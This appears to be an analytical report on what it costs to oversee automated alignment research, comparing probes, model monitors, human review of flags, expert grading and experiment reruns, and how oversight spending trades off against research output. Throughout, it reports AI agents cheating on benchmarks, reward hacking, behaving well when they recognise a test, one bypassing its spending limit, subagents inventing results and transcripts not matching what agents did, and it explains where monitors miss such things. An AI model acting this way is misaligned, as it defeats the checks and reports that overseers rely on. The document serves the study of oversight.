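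Research transcripts are also longer, and the evidence in them is more scattered. Cunningham and colleagues limited conversations to 20,000 tokens when they analysed their probes, while the estimate for Anthropic's August experiment assumed research transcripts ten times as long. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are harmful wherever they appear, but a research script may look ordinary without the plan behind it. To judge the script, the monitor also needs to know the experiment's purpose and enough about the subject to recognise a bad design.

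The probe also saves less compute when ordinary conversations resemble the forbidden ones. Alignment researchers often write about deception and cheating, so a probe for deception would probably flag a lot of honest work. If it sent half of the traffic to the second stage instead of 5.5%, that stage would use nine times as much compute, and an overhead of 1% would become about 9%. A similar problem may be why OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents without the probes.

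### When reasoning becomes harder to monitor

In its December study, OpenAI found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs had not noticeably reduced monitorability, though it warned that larger runs might. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that the gap appears at most output lengths.

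This kind of decline increases the compute needed per detection even if the overhead ratio stays the same. Suppose a monitor caught 80% of an older worker's misconduct and catches 60% of a newer one's, with the same frequency of misconduct and the same monitoring compute. Each detection now takes a third more compute. To get back to 80%, the developer needs a second check that catches half of what the first one misses. If that check is another full reading that uses as much compute as the first, an overhead of 10% becomes 20%. If each check also wrongly flags 5% of honest work, and they flag different transcripts, false alarms roughly double.

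The second check is worth paying for only if it detects problems the first one misses. A stronger monitor may be enough if the evidence is still in the worker's reasoning but is less obvious. The developer could also let the worker reason for longer, since longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor, but would pay the output price for every extra token.

If the evidence is missing from the text, the developer needs another source, which could be anything from an activation probe, which takes little compute, to a full audit, which takes much more. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. It has also begun monitoring all customer use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls a "significant compute cost", but it gives no amount. This is in addition to the internal monitoring covered by its August estimate.

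### What one more detection costs

In all of these tests, the researchers know which cases contain the behaviour they are looking for, or can at least estimate how many do, so they can measure how many more cases a monitor catches, and how many more false alarms it raises, when it uses more compute. The compute needed per detection also depends heavily on how often automated researchers misbehave in ordinary work, which these tests do not measure.

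Suppose each transcript takes $6 of the worker's inference, as in the estimate for Anthropic's August experiment. The developer lets its monitor think for longer, which adds 5%, or $0.30 per transcript, and raises the detection rate from 80% to 90%. Over 100,000 transcripts, the extra thinking costs $30,000:

| Share of transcripts with misconduct | Extra cases caught | Cost per extra case |
|---|---|---|
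| 2.4% | 240 | $125 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | $30,000 |

At the rate of cheating that Chen and colleagues found, catching each additional case costs about four times the $31 average estimated earlier for scanning and rereading the transcripts. At the lowest rate, catching one more case costs the developer $30,000. That would be a poor use of money to catch a worker resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score, but cheap to catch one sabotaging a safety test that the company was about to rely on.

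The improvement from 80% to 90% may not carry over to real research either. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests may be unrealistic, that models may recognise them as tests, and that many kinds of behaviour remain untested. A monitor tuned to detect known tricks could score well and still miss a new one. Better-behaved models make detection harder to measure because they produce fewer examples of misconduct. Researchers can compensate by collecting more responses, but that takes more compute.

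Labelled tests are more reliable for comparing monitors, because every monitor is tested on the same cases. If GPT-6.1 Sol with long reasoning catches as much as Astra with brief reasoning, and costs 12% of the worker's bill instead of 15%, the developer has a good reason to choose Sol, even without knowing how often its workers misbehave.

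## Why checking the research costs more than watching the researcher

Even if a monitor caught every case of misconduct, a developer would still not know whether the honest work was correct. Judging whether a finding is true may require different evidence from judging whether the agent broke a rule.

Suppose a developer asks an automated researcher to test whether a new model is scheming. The agent writes 500 scenarios in which the model could gain something by deceiving people, runs them, and finds no deception. It follows every rule, and its report describes exactly what it did. But it saves the scenarios in a file called scheming_test.py, and the model can see the file name, so it recognises the test and behaves well. Bowkis and colleagues give this file name as an example of a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. A monitor looking for cheating would find nothing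 to flag, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

An agent can also cheat and still report something true, as one did in Anthropic's August experiment when it repeated a method that already worked well.

### Paying people to judge the flags

Models can do most of the searching for broken rules, but people usually make the final decision. According to GovAI, human reviewers at AI companies judge whether flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

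Chen and colleagues gave the final judgement to a second model instead. Their experiment still provides a basis for estimating what human reviewers would have cost, since it produced 1,601 transcripts with 39 confirmed cases of cheating. The estimate also needs several assumptions:

- The 39 confirmed cases were the only ones.
- The monitor catches 95% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest transcripts.
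- A reviewer spends 30 minutes on each flagged transcript and costs $150 an hour, the rate for human researchers in that experiment.
- All 50 agents ran for the full 48 hours. That makes 2,400 agent-hours, or $9,600 of inference at $4 an hour.

The monitor would flag 37 of the 39 cheating transcripts and 78 of the 1,562 honest ones. Reviewing all 115 would take about 58 hours and cost about $8,600, or 90% of the agents' inference cost. By the earlier estimate, the monitoring models added only about 16%.

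False alarms account for two thirds of the reviewers' time, so the cost depends heavily on how often the monitor raises them:

| Honest transcripts wrongly flagged | Transcripts to review | Cost at 10 minutes each | At 30 minutes | At 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53 | $1,300 | $4,000 | $15,800 |
| 5% | 115 | $2,900 | $8,600 | $34,500 |
| 10% | 193 | $4,800 | $14,500 | $58,000 |

Reading a transcript of 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 words, would take more than ten hours at 240 words a minute. Reading all 115 in full would cost about $180,000. In half an hour, a reviewer can read only a summary and the suspicious passages, and a model will probably have written the summary and selected the passages.

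A copy of Claude Opus 4.8 could read a flagged transcript in full for about $1 at the prices assumed earlier, compared with $75 for half an hour of a person's time. Companies therefore have a strong reason to let models sort the flags first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and that people review about 50 of them. At half an hour each, those reviews would cost $3,750 a week. Reviewing all 100,000 would cost $7.5 million a week and keep 1,250 people busy full time.

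Those monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand. At that rate, they would have flagged two or three of the 1,601 transcripts in the August experiment, far fewer than the 39 that contained cheating. The company-wide monitors may be designed to catch more serious behaviour, but a developer that wanted to catch ordinary research cheating would have to handle many more flags.

Searches for past incidents can produce even more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one such search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. At half an hour each, people would need 4.6 million hours to review them. Anthropic used its own models and tools for studying their inner workings to establish what had happened.

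Automatic sorting saves money, but it can discard real cases. Companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they wrote to include harmful actions. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many reach a person after the later filters. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of serious cases, the filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they receive. The company then catches about 68% of serious cases, although it can truthfully report that its monitor flags 95%.

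Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers at the end of such a system. They suggest planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. US airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. In the example above, 76 of every 100 planted flaws would reach a reviewer, so every 100 planted would cost about $5,700 in reviewers' time.

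### How honest research can mislead

All of this money goes toward checking whether the agents behaved properly, but the main argument of Bowkis and colleagues applies even if the agents did.

In their account, the research helps a developer make an overall safety assessment before deploying a new model. They define this assessment as an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming, and the developer has to build it from many separate results. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. An undetected error could therefore affect later assessments too.

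The next premise is that some of the work is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't state a rule for deciding. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

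Alignment research contains at least two tasks of this kind. Researchers have to decide what a test result implies about a model's behaviour outside the test, and they have to combine many uncertain results into one estimate. Physicists once believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, and gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A developer that misjudges a dangerous model may not be able to correct its mistake as safely as they did.

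Bowkis and colleagues then argue that agents' errors will be harder for people to spot than human errors. Agents make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, such as the revealing file name. They can also produce research faster than people can read it carefully, and may one day rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

Similar models can make the same mistake in many studies at once, and human reviewers share biases too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a model is not scheming but depend on the same unproven assumption about how models behave.

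Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the developer starts by thinking that the model is as likely to be scheming as not. Each study will certainly give a reassuring result if the model is not scheming, and will do so half the time if it is. After ten independent reassuring studies, the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten studies would be reassuring whatever the model was like. The probability of scheming is then

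$$P = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 + 1} \approx 9\%$$

Another hundred studies based on the same assumption would leave the probability at about 9%, even if the developer checked each one carefully, so one study that tested the assumption could be more useful than all of them.

The evidence for the argument is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite many errors by current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. But people noticed those errors, so they do not show how many go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues also infer from how developers train agents that agents' mistakes overlap more than people's, but they do not measure the overlap.

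### How far benchmarks help

One reply is that researchers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing problems with objective benchmarks, as Chen and colleagues did. Ding and colleagues describe a stronger check in mathematics, where an agent can submit its proof to a proof assistant, a program that mechanically verifies every step.

The reply works well for part of the earlier deception example. A program can confirm the claimed score within minutes, and tests on other benchmarks can show that a method works on only one, as they did with Chen and colleagues' prompt injection method.

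Benchmarks help less when the developer wants to know whether the model will deceive people in real use. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does, so someone has to judge how closely the tests resemble real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may do well on every benchmark. Someone also has to judge whether good scores on ten known failings are much evidence about failings that nobody has thought to test.

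A benchmark can at least spread the cost of human judgement over many results. Chen and colleagues' agents produced about 160 methods for each failing. Checking one benchmark cost about $250 of a researcher's time by the earlier estimate, or less than $2 for each method scored on it. But any flaw the researcher overlooks in the benchmark affects all 160 scores. Bowkis and colleagues expect this danger to grow when agents start designing their own measures of success.

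### Why more copies of a reviewer may not help

For questions that a benchmark can't settle, a developer could ask several copies of a model to review the work. If each copy misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, three copies will all miss a given error 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that 10% of errors are invisible to every copy, and that each copy independently misses 30% of the others. Three copies together will miss

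$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3^3 \approx 12.4\%$$

If each review costs 10% of the worker's inference, as a single reading did in the earlier example, the results are:

| Copies reviewing the work | Cost, as a share of the worker's inference | Errors missed if misses are independent | Errors missed if 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 30% | 2.7% | 12% |
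| 5 | 50% | 0.2% | 10% |

With shared blind spots, going from three copies to five adds 20% to the worker's bill and catches only two more errors in every hundred. Replacing one of the three copies with a different model could catch more, at no extra cost if the two models are priced the same. If the replacement could recognise half of the errors that the copies always miss, and was otherwise just as good, the three reviewers would miss 7.4% of errors instead of 12.4%. Cunningham and colleagues' combination of a probe and a classifier had a similar advantage.

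The 10% figure is invented, and the true share is hard to measure. A developer could plant known errors and count the ones that every copy missed. But people would have to think of those errors first, so the test might leave out the kinds nobody expects.

### What happened when experts judged the work

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) compares the judgement of AI reviewers with that of human experts. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers had already spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

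One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. This matters for safety because a model's personality can affect how readily it cheats. The other question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for inference, and a separate GPU budget.

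The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned the promising ones too early. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

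Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and their exchanges with the model, and found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and described their limitations at length. A monitor might have flagged an access token that one agent saved in its code, but it would have found no misconduct behind the unsupported conclusions. Some collaborators on the study thought that settling so early on a negative result resembled reward hacking, so the line between misconduct and poor judgement is not always clear.

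Grading the papers took much more effort than reading transcripts for misconduct. Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because each needed an expert on the question and days of reviewing. They do not give hours or costs. If a review took two eight-hour days at $150 an hour, it would cost $2,400. The agent in the project on tables used 41% of its $3,000 budget, or about $1,230, so the review would cost about twice as much as the inference that produced the paper. A monitor that added 10% to the inference cost would add about $120.

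A developer would not need an expert to review everything, but reviewing just the ten winning methods in Anthropic's August experiment would cost $24,000 if each took two days. That is two and a half times the inference cost of the whole experiment and nearly three times the estimated cost of having people review the flagged transcripts. Methods with benchmark scores might take less time to review than a full conference paper.

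AI reviewers would cost much less. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could get reviews from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI tools. One of the tools cost $60 per review. In fifteen rounds, the copy never recommended accepting either paper. It also noticed many of the faults that the experts later found, including the claim that no signal could work, which was based on a few that had failed.

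In five cases, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught the problem each time. This is evidence that copies of a model can sometimes catch one another's mistakes. The reviews were less useful for judging which faults mattered most. They listed serious objections alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts.

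Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Before replacing a $2,400 review with a $60 one, a developer would need to know that the AI reviewer could also recognise good work. To establish that, experts would have to grade a mixture of good and bad papers.

Human reviews are not fully reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Hiring a second expert to guard against this would double the cost. People can also defer too much to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which the organisers secretly assigned agents an option to favour, and the people working with them chose that option 86% of the time.

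The study covers only two papers, so it cannot show how often agents' findings are wrong. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the project on tables and saw many of the same failings, but stronger models have since appeared. Those models may do better research, but an expert may also need longer to find any remaining mistakes.

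### Rerunning small and large experiments

A developer can check some results by running the experiment again. Unlike reading the transcript, this doesn't require the auditor to trust the worker's record of what happened. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that in the Hugging Face incident, the commands and outputs in some transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done.

To repeat a run exactly, the auditor needs the code and also the seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A developer can have its agents save these with almost no extra compute, which spares the auditor from reconstructing them.

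The cost of the rerun itself depends mainly on the size of the experiment. The table below uses the earlier H200 price of $4.59 an hour for every experiment, although some ran on older, cheaper GPUs. The last row is an invented example of 1,000 GPUs running for 30 days.

| Experiment | GPU-hours | One rerun | Five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model in Anthropic's August experiment | 0.5 | $2.30 | $11 |
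| One run of the personality experiment | 7 | $32 | $161 |
| The same agent's last test of a new method | 27 | $124 | $620 |
| Large training run (invented) | 720,000 | $3.3 million | $16.5 million |

Rerunning the half-hour experiment five times would cost less than five minutes of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, so the developer could easily do this for every method it was considering. Repeating the large training run even once would cost as much as the original, so the developer would have to rely on other evidence, such as the records of the original run, new tests of the finished model, or a smaller version of the experiment.

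Even a perfect rerun confirms only what the experiment measured. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study supplied code that reproduced every result in their papers. Rerunning it would have confirmed that the signals they tried failed, but it would not have supported the claim that no signal could work.

An auditor may also draw the wrong conclusion about a large model from a small rerun. For a few hundred dollars, an auditor could have repeated one of Wen and colleagues' small experiments many times without discovering that the method would not clearly improve Claude Sonnet 4. Discovering that required running the more expensive test on the large model.

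## What oversight does to the budget for automated alignment research

A developer can oversee research with a classifier that adds almost nothing to the bill, or it can rerun every experiment. The table applies four overhead ratios to a fixed budget of $1 million:

| Overhead ratio | Source of the figure | Left for research |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Anthropic's figure for classifiers that screen conversations | $990,000 (99%) |
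| 20% | OpenAI's estimate for monitoring its own agents | $833,000 (83%) |
| 60% | Worked example: a monitor at the worker's price rereads a 100-turn transcript after every turn, with a cache | $625,000 (62.5%) |
| 100% | Worked example: the developer reruns every project once | $500,000 (50%) |

Only the 1% and 20% rows use figures from companies. Neither company measured alignment research separately, and 1% is probably too low for it.

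The table also applies each ratio to the whole research bill. If the 20% applied only to inference, and experiments made up half of the bill, the developer would have $909,000 left for research.

### How much research the lost money would have bought

A developer that spends 17% less on research doesn't necessarily learn 17% less, because the last dollars may achieve less than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe such relationships with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. If research output is proportional to spending raised to the power *a*, the elasticity is *a*, and an overhead ratio of *r* leaves the developer with this share of its output:

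$$(1+r)^{-a}$$

| Overhead ratio | Output lost if *a* = 1 | If *a* = 0.5 (square root) | If *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 17% | 9% | 4% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 21% | 9% |
| 100% | 50% | 29% | 13% |

The best evidence on the value of *a* comes from *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a system of agents that enter machine-learning competitions. Each agent has its own GPU, and the agents build on a shared pool of solutions. The score is the percentage of human competitors they beat. After 24 hours, one agent scored 56.8, four scored 71.2 and eight scored 71.8. Going from four agents to eight doubled the GPU time, but the gain was well within the noise.

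A formula in the paper fits the scores closely. For *N* agents working for *t* hours, the predicted score is

$$P = 100 \cdot \frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = 0.973 \, \log_{10}(2.631\,t + 1) \, \log_{10}(4.854\,N + 1)$$

Here *g* is the number of human competitors the agents beat for each one they fail to beat. It's a better measure of lost output than the score because the score can't rise above 100.

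The formula predicts a score of 78.0 if eight agents work for 72 hours. On the same budget, a 20% overhead would cut the time to 60 hours and the score to 77.4, and a 100% overhead would cut the time to 36 hours and the score to 75.5. *g* would fall from 3.55 to 3.43 with the 20% overhead and to 3.08 with the 100% overhead, which are losses of about 3% and 13%. These are close to the losses in the column for *a* = 0.2.

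Changing the model made a much bigger difference. Replacing Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the system's score after 24 hours from 71.8 to 81.5. By the formula, a 20% overhead would lower the 24-hour score by about one point. A developer could therefore lose more research by keeping its newest model away from alignment work than by spending compute to monitor it.

In other experiments, extra compute also achieved little late in a run. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of research tasks for agents, most gains came early and progress usually levelled off after about nine hours. Agents then used much of their compute on retries, debugging and repeating similar experiments. In a more extreme case, described in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a system called CORAL tried to write faster GPU code. Its last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but it went on to use a billion. With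 the same total, the developer could have reached that improvement and used more than three times as many tokens on oversight as on research.

Meng and colleagues doubled the experiment budget from $500 to $1,000 for four pairings of an agent and a benchmark. Three scores rose, two of them by less than three percentage points. In the fourth pairing, Claude Opus 5 spent almost twice as much as before and scored six points lower. No run used its whole budget, so a slightly smaller budget might not have changed the results. Each result comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of the difference.

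These diminishing returns depend partly on how the developer organises the agents. *Stateless Language Agents* proposes a system that keeps its own record of results and gives each agent a different experiment. The system beat the alternatives on every task when all used their full budgets. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares agents working alone, one large team, and several smaller teams in parallel. The parallel teams did best, and their advantage over agents working alone grew with the budget. If a developer learns to use large budgets well, it will give up more research for each dollar it spends on oversight.

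The loss is also larger if the developer would have spent the money on another problem instead of on a longer attempt at the same one. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on ten failings. With a 20% overhead and the same total budget, they could have covered about eight. If the ten failings mattered equally, the loss would be 17%, as in the column for *a* = 1. A developer would probably drop the least important problems first, which would make the loss smaller.

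Estimates for whole companies suggest an exponent below one half. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.43. It interprets a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project as requiring a speed-up of about eight times for the same doubling, which implies 0.33, and Anthropic's own estimate as requiring about 40 times, which implies 0.19. These are guesses about the speed of labour, so they only roughly indicate the effect of spending.

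A percentage loss can also be expressed as a delay. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If the output of automated alignment research also doubled every year, a 9% loss would put a developer about seven weeks behind, and a 29% loss six months behind. Nobody has shown that alignment research is speeding up at that rate.

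### The bill for a whole company

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If each cost $4 an hour, the rate in Anthropic's August experiment, a year of their work would cost

$$30{,}000 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \times \$4 \approx \$1.05 \text{ billion}$$

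A 20% overhead would add about $210 million. This is only an illustration, because the 20% comes from a different company.

The $4 rate may also be far too low, because it leaves out GPUs and comes from agents that spent part of their time waiting for small models to train.

OpenAI's figures suggest a higher rate. Its median researcher uses more than $600 of tokens a day, and its 90th-percentile researcher uses more than $7,000. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 and another 40% use at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day. Agents do 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work, or about 25 agent-hours per researcher, so $940 a day is roughly $38 per agent-hour.

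At $38 an hour, 30,000 agents would cost about $10 billion a year, and a 20% overhead for oversight would add about $2 billion. This calculation combines figures from two companies, and OpenAI's two measures may not cover exactly the same usage. Even so, the bill could easily be several times the $210 million estimate.

Most of that money would pay to monitor work other than alignment research. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the part used for research carried out by AI. According to The Business Times, Anthropic considers these shares conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

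If 12% of the $1.05 billion went to automated safety research, that research would cost $126 million, and monitoring it at 20% would add $25 million. How much money is left for safety research depends heavily on which budget pays for monitoring. If each project pays for its own from its existing budget, safety research keeps 83% of its money. Monitoring all 30,000 agents would cost $210 million, so paying for it from the $126 million safety budget would leave nothing for research.

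Anthropic's monitoring already operates on this scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that a monitor checks every action by these agents before they carry it out, usually within seconds. In August, the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000, some of which were probably harmless. At $4 an hour and a 20% overhead, monitoring would have cost about $18 million that month, or up to $840 for each blocked action.

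### Paying once to build a better monitor

An overhead ratio based on running costs leaves out what a developer spends on building the monitor. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) proposes to find out how to spend $10 million to $100 million on building extremely good monitors for coding agents. Apollo, which tests AI systems for scheming, calls this the best case and has not shown that the money would produce such a monitor.

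Apollo expects monitoring to benefit from large-scale spending partly because researchers can create almost unlimited training data. Apollo takes records of real coding agents and inserts failures from a library of more than 40 types, so it knows roughly what a monitor should find. Next, it wants to train attackers and monitors against each other over many rounds. At full scale, hundreds of teams of AI attackers would compete against hundreds of teams of defenders.

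The cost of building a monitor is the same however much the developer uses it. Spread over one year, it adds the following to each agent-hour:

| Agents running all year | Agent-hours | Added by a $10 million monitor | Added by a $100 million monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 876,000 | $11.42 | $114.16 |
| 1,000 | 8.8 million | $1.14 | $11.42 |
| 30,000 | 263 million | $0.04 | $0.38 |

Building the monitor would add 1% to 10% to the cost of the work done by 30,000 agents at $4 an hour. With only 100 agents, building even the cheaper monitor would cost nearly three times as much as the work itself.

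A better monitor could also lower the running cost. If it cut the overhead from 20% to 10%, the developer would save $0.40 per agent-hour. The developer would recover $10 million after 25 million agent-hours, or about 2,900 agents working for a year. Recovering $100 million in a year would take about 28,500 agents. Only a very large developer could justify spending $100 million by these savings alone, although several smaller ones could share a monitor.

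The fixed cost per hour also depends on how long the monitor stays useful. It would double if new workers behaved so differently that the developer had to rebuild the monitor every six months. Apollo wants data sources that it can refresh easily, so that it can update its monitors as the agents change.

Apollo Research's early results suggest ways to balance one-time and ongoing compute use. Fine-tuning a monitor, which means training it further on examples of the task, clearly improved detection. So did an ensemble, in which several monitors judge the same transcript. Fine-tuning mostly uses compute up front, whereas an ensemble of three similar monitors roughly triples the compute needed to read transcripts for as long as the developer uses it. More elaborate designs, including debates between monitors, had not beaten simple ensembles.

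Apollo hopes to hand much of this work to automated researchers, because they can measure progress by a score. It warns that its current agents still regularly game their metrics and that some of their output is useless. The developer would therefore also have to budget for overseeing the agents that build the monitor.

### When a check pays for itself

The calculations so far count all research output as useful. A developer that checks nothing gets more results for its money, but some of them are wrong, and it doesn't know which.

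In the following example, $1 million pays for 1,000 results if the developer spends nothing on oversight, and 20% of results are wrong. A check with a 20% overhead catches 80% of the wrong results and mistakenly discards 5% of the valid ones:

| | No check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Results produced | 1,000 | 833 |
| Results accepted | 1,000 | 667 |
| Valid results accepted | 800 | 633 |
| Wrong results accepted | 200 | 33 |

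With the check, the developer accepts a third fewer results, made up of 167 valid ones and 167 wrong ones. The total drop overstates the loss, because half of it is wrong results. The check is therefore worthwhile if accepting a wrong result does more harm than accepting a valid one does good.

The same comparison works for other cases. Let *w* be the share of results that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of valid results that it discards. Let *H* be the harm from accepting a wrong result divided by the benefit of accepting a valid one. If output is proportional to spending, the check is worthwhile when

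$$H > \frac{(1-w)(r+f)}{w(r+d)}$$

The threshold depends heavily on how often results are wrong. With the same check, *H* has to exceed 1 when 20% of results are wrong, about 10 when 2.4% are wrong, and 250 when one in 1,000 is wrong. If research has diminishing returns, the developer loses less output by spending compute on the check, so the threshold is lower.

A harm of ten times the benefit is plausible for a false finding in alignment research, because it can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. A false finding about a minor improvement to a training method may waste no more than a day of work. A developer should therefore spend more on checking results that will influence a decision to release a model.

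Anthropic's August experiment illustrates the less serious case. By the earlier estimate, the monitors cost about $1,600, or $41 for each of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, which is the cost of 16 minutes of a researcher's time. If a researcher would otherwise have spent half an hour following up the method used in each case, the monitoring saved money. But researchers might have ignored nearly all of these methods anyway, since only one had ranked near the top of its leaderboard.

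Some checks make up for the compute they use by improving the research as it happens. *AIRA_2* tested a simple example. When agents calculated their own scores on data they had split themselves, lucky splits and bugs led them towards bad solutions. In some cases, a bug gave a perfect score to a worthless program, and the agents made no further progress. *AIRA_2* fixed this by scoring every solution on the same data, hidden from the agents.

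Hidden scoring raised the final result by 13 points after 24 hours and by 18.4 points after 72. Eight agents with hidden scoring did at least as well in three hours as eight agents without it did in 72. Hidden scoring would have been worthwhile even if it had used many times as much compute as the research. In practice, it mainly required setting aside a fifth of the training data.

Reliable scoring also makes running many attempts more useful. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* notes that choosing the best team would be a separate problem without a way to verify the results. A developer that saved money on verification might pay for 20 attempts and be unable to tell which one worked.

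Monitoring can also save research money by letting researchers stop a run early. In the experiment by Meng and colleagues, Opus 5's runs cost about $382 each in training and other services. The researchers stopped another run near its start, after Opus 5 bypassed its spending limit, and may have avoided paying that much for results they couldn't use.

A check for stalled work could save even more. In the CORAL run, 77% of the tokens came after the last improvement, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions used no tools. A program that counted tool calls could have detected these sessions with almost no compute. The developer would have saved less than 77% of the tokens, though, because the count could not have shown at 231 million tokens that the last improvement had already come.

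### Why cheaper tokens may not lower the ratio

ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index of average token prices that fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September. This average can fall because buyers switch to cheaper models, so the drop doesn't mean that every model's price halved.

If the worker's and the monitor's prices both halve, the overhead ratio stays the same. The $1.05 billion of research in the earlier illustration would cost $525 million, and monitoring it at 20% would cost $105 million instead of $210 million. If the developer used the savings to do twice as much research, monitoring would cost $210 million again.

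The ratio of monitoring cost to worker cost falls only if the monitor becomes cheaper relative to the worker or the developer monitors with fewer tokens. If competition halves the worker's price while the developer keeps the same monitor at the same price, the ratio rises from 20% to 40%.

Cheaper tokens also make monitoring less expensive relative to the rest of the bill. In Anthropic's August experiment, where training took an estimated 28% of each agent's bill, monitoring that cost 20% as much as inference would have added 14% to the total. If token prices halved and GPU prices stayed the same, it would add 11%. Cheaper tokens would not reduce the cost of rerunning the training, so audits that repeat experiments would become a larger part of the cost of oversight.

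Falling token prices would make human review more expensive relative to inference. If token prices halved and wages did not change, the cost of having people review flagged transcripts would rise from 90% of the cost of inference, as estimated earlier, to 180%.

A developer could respond by giving models more of the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes progress on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. Models may therefore be able to take over much of the routine work of rerunning experiments, leaving people more time to judge whether the results support the conclusions.
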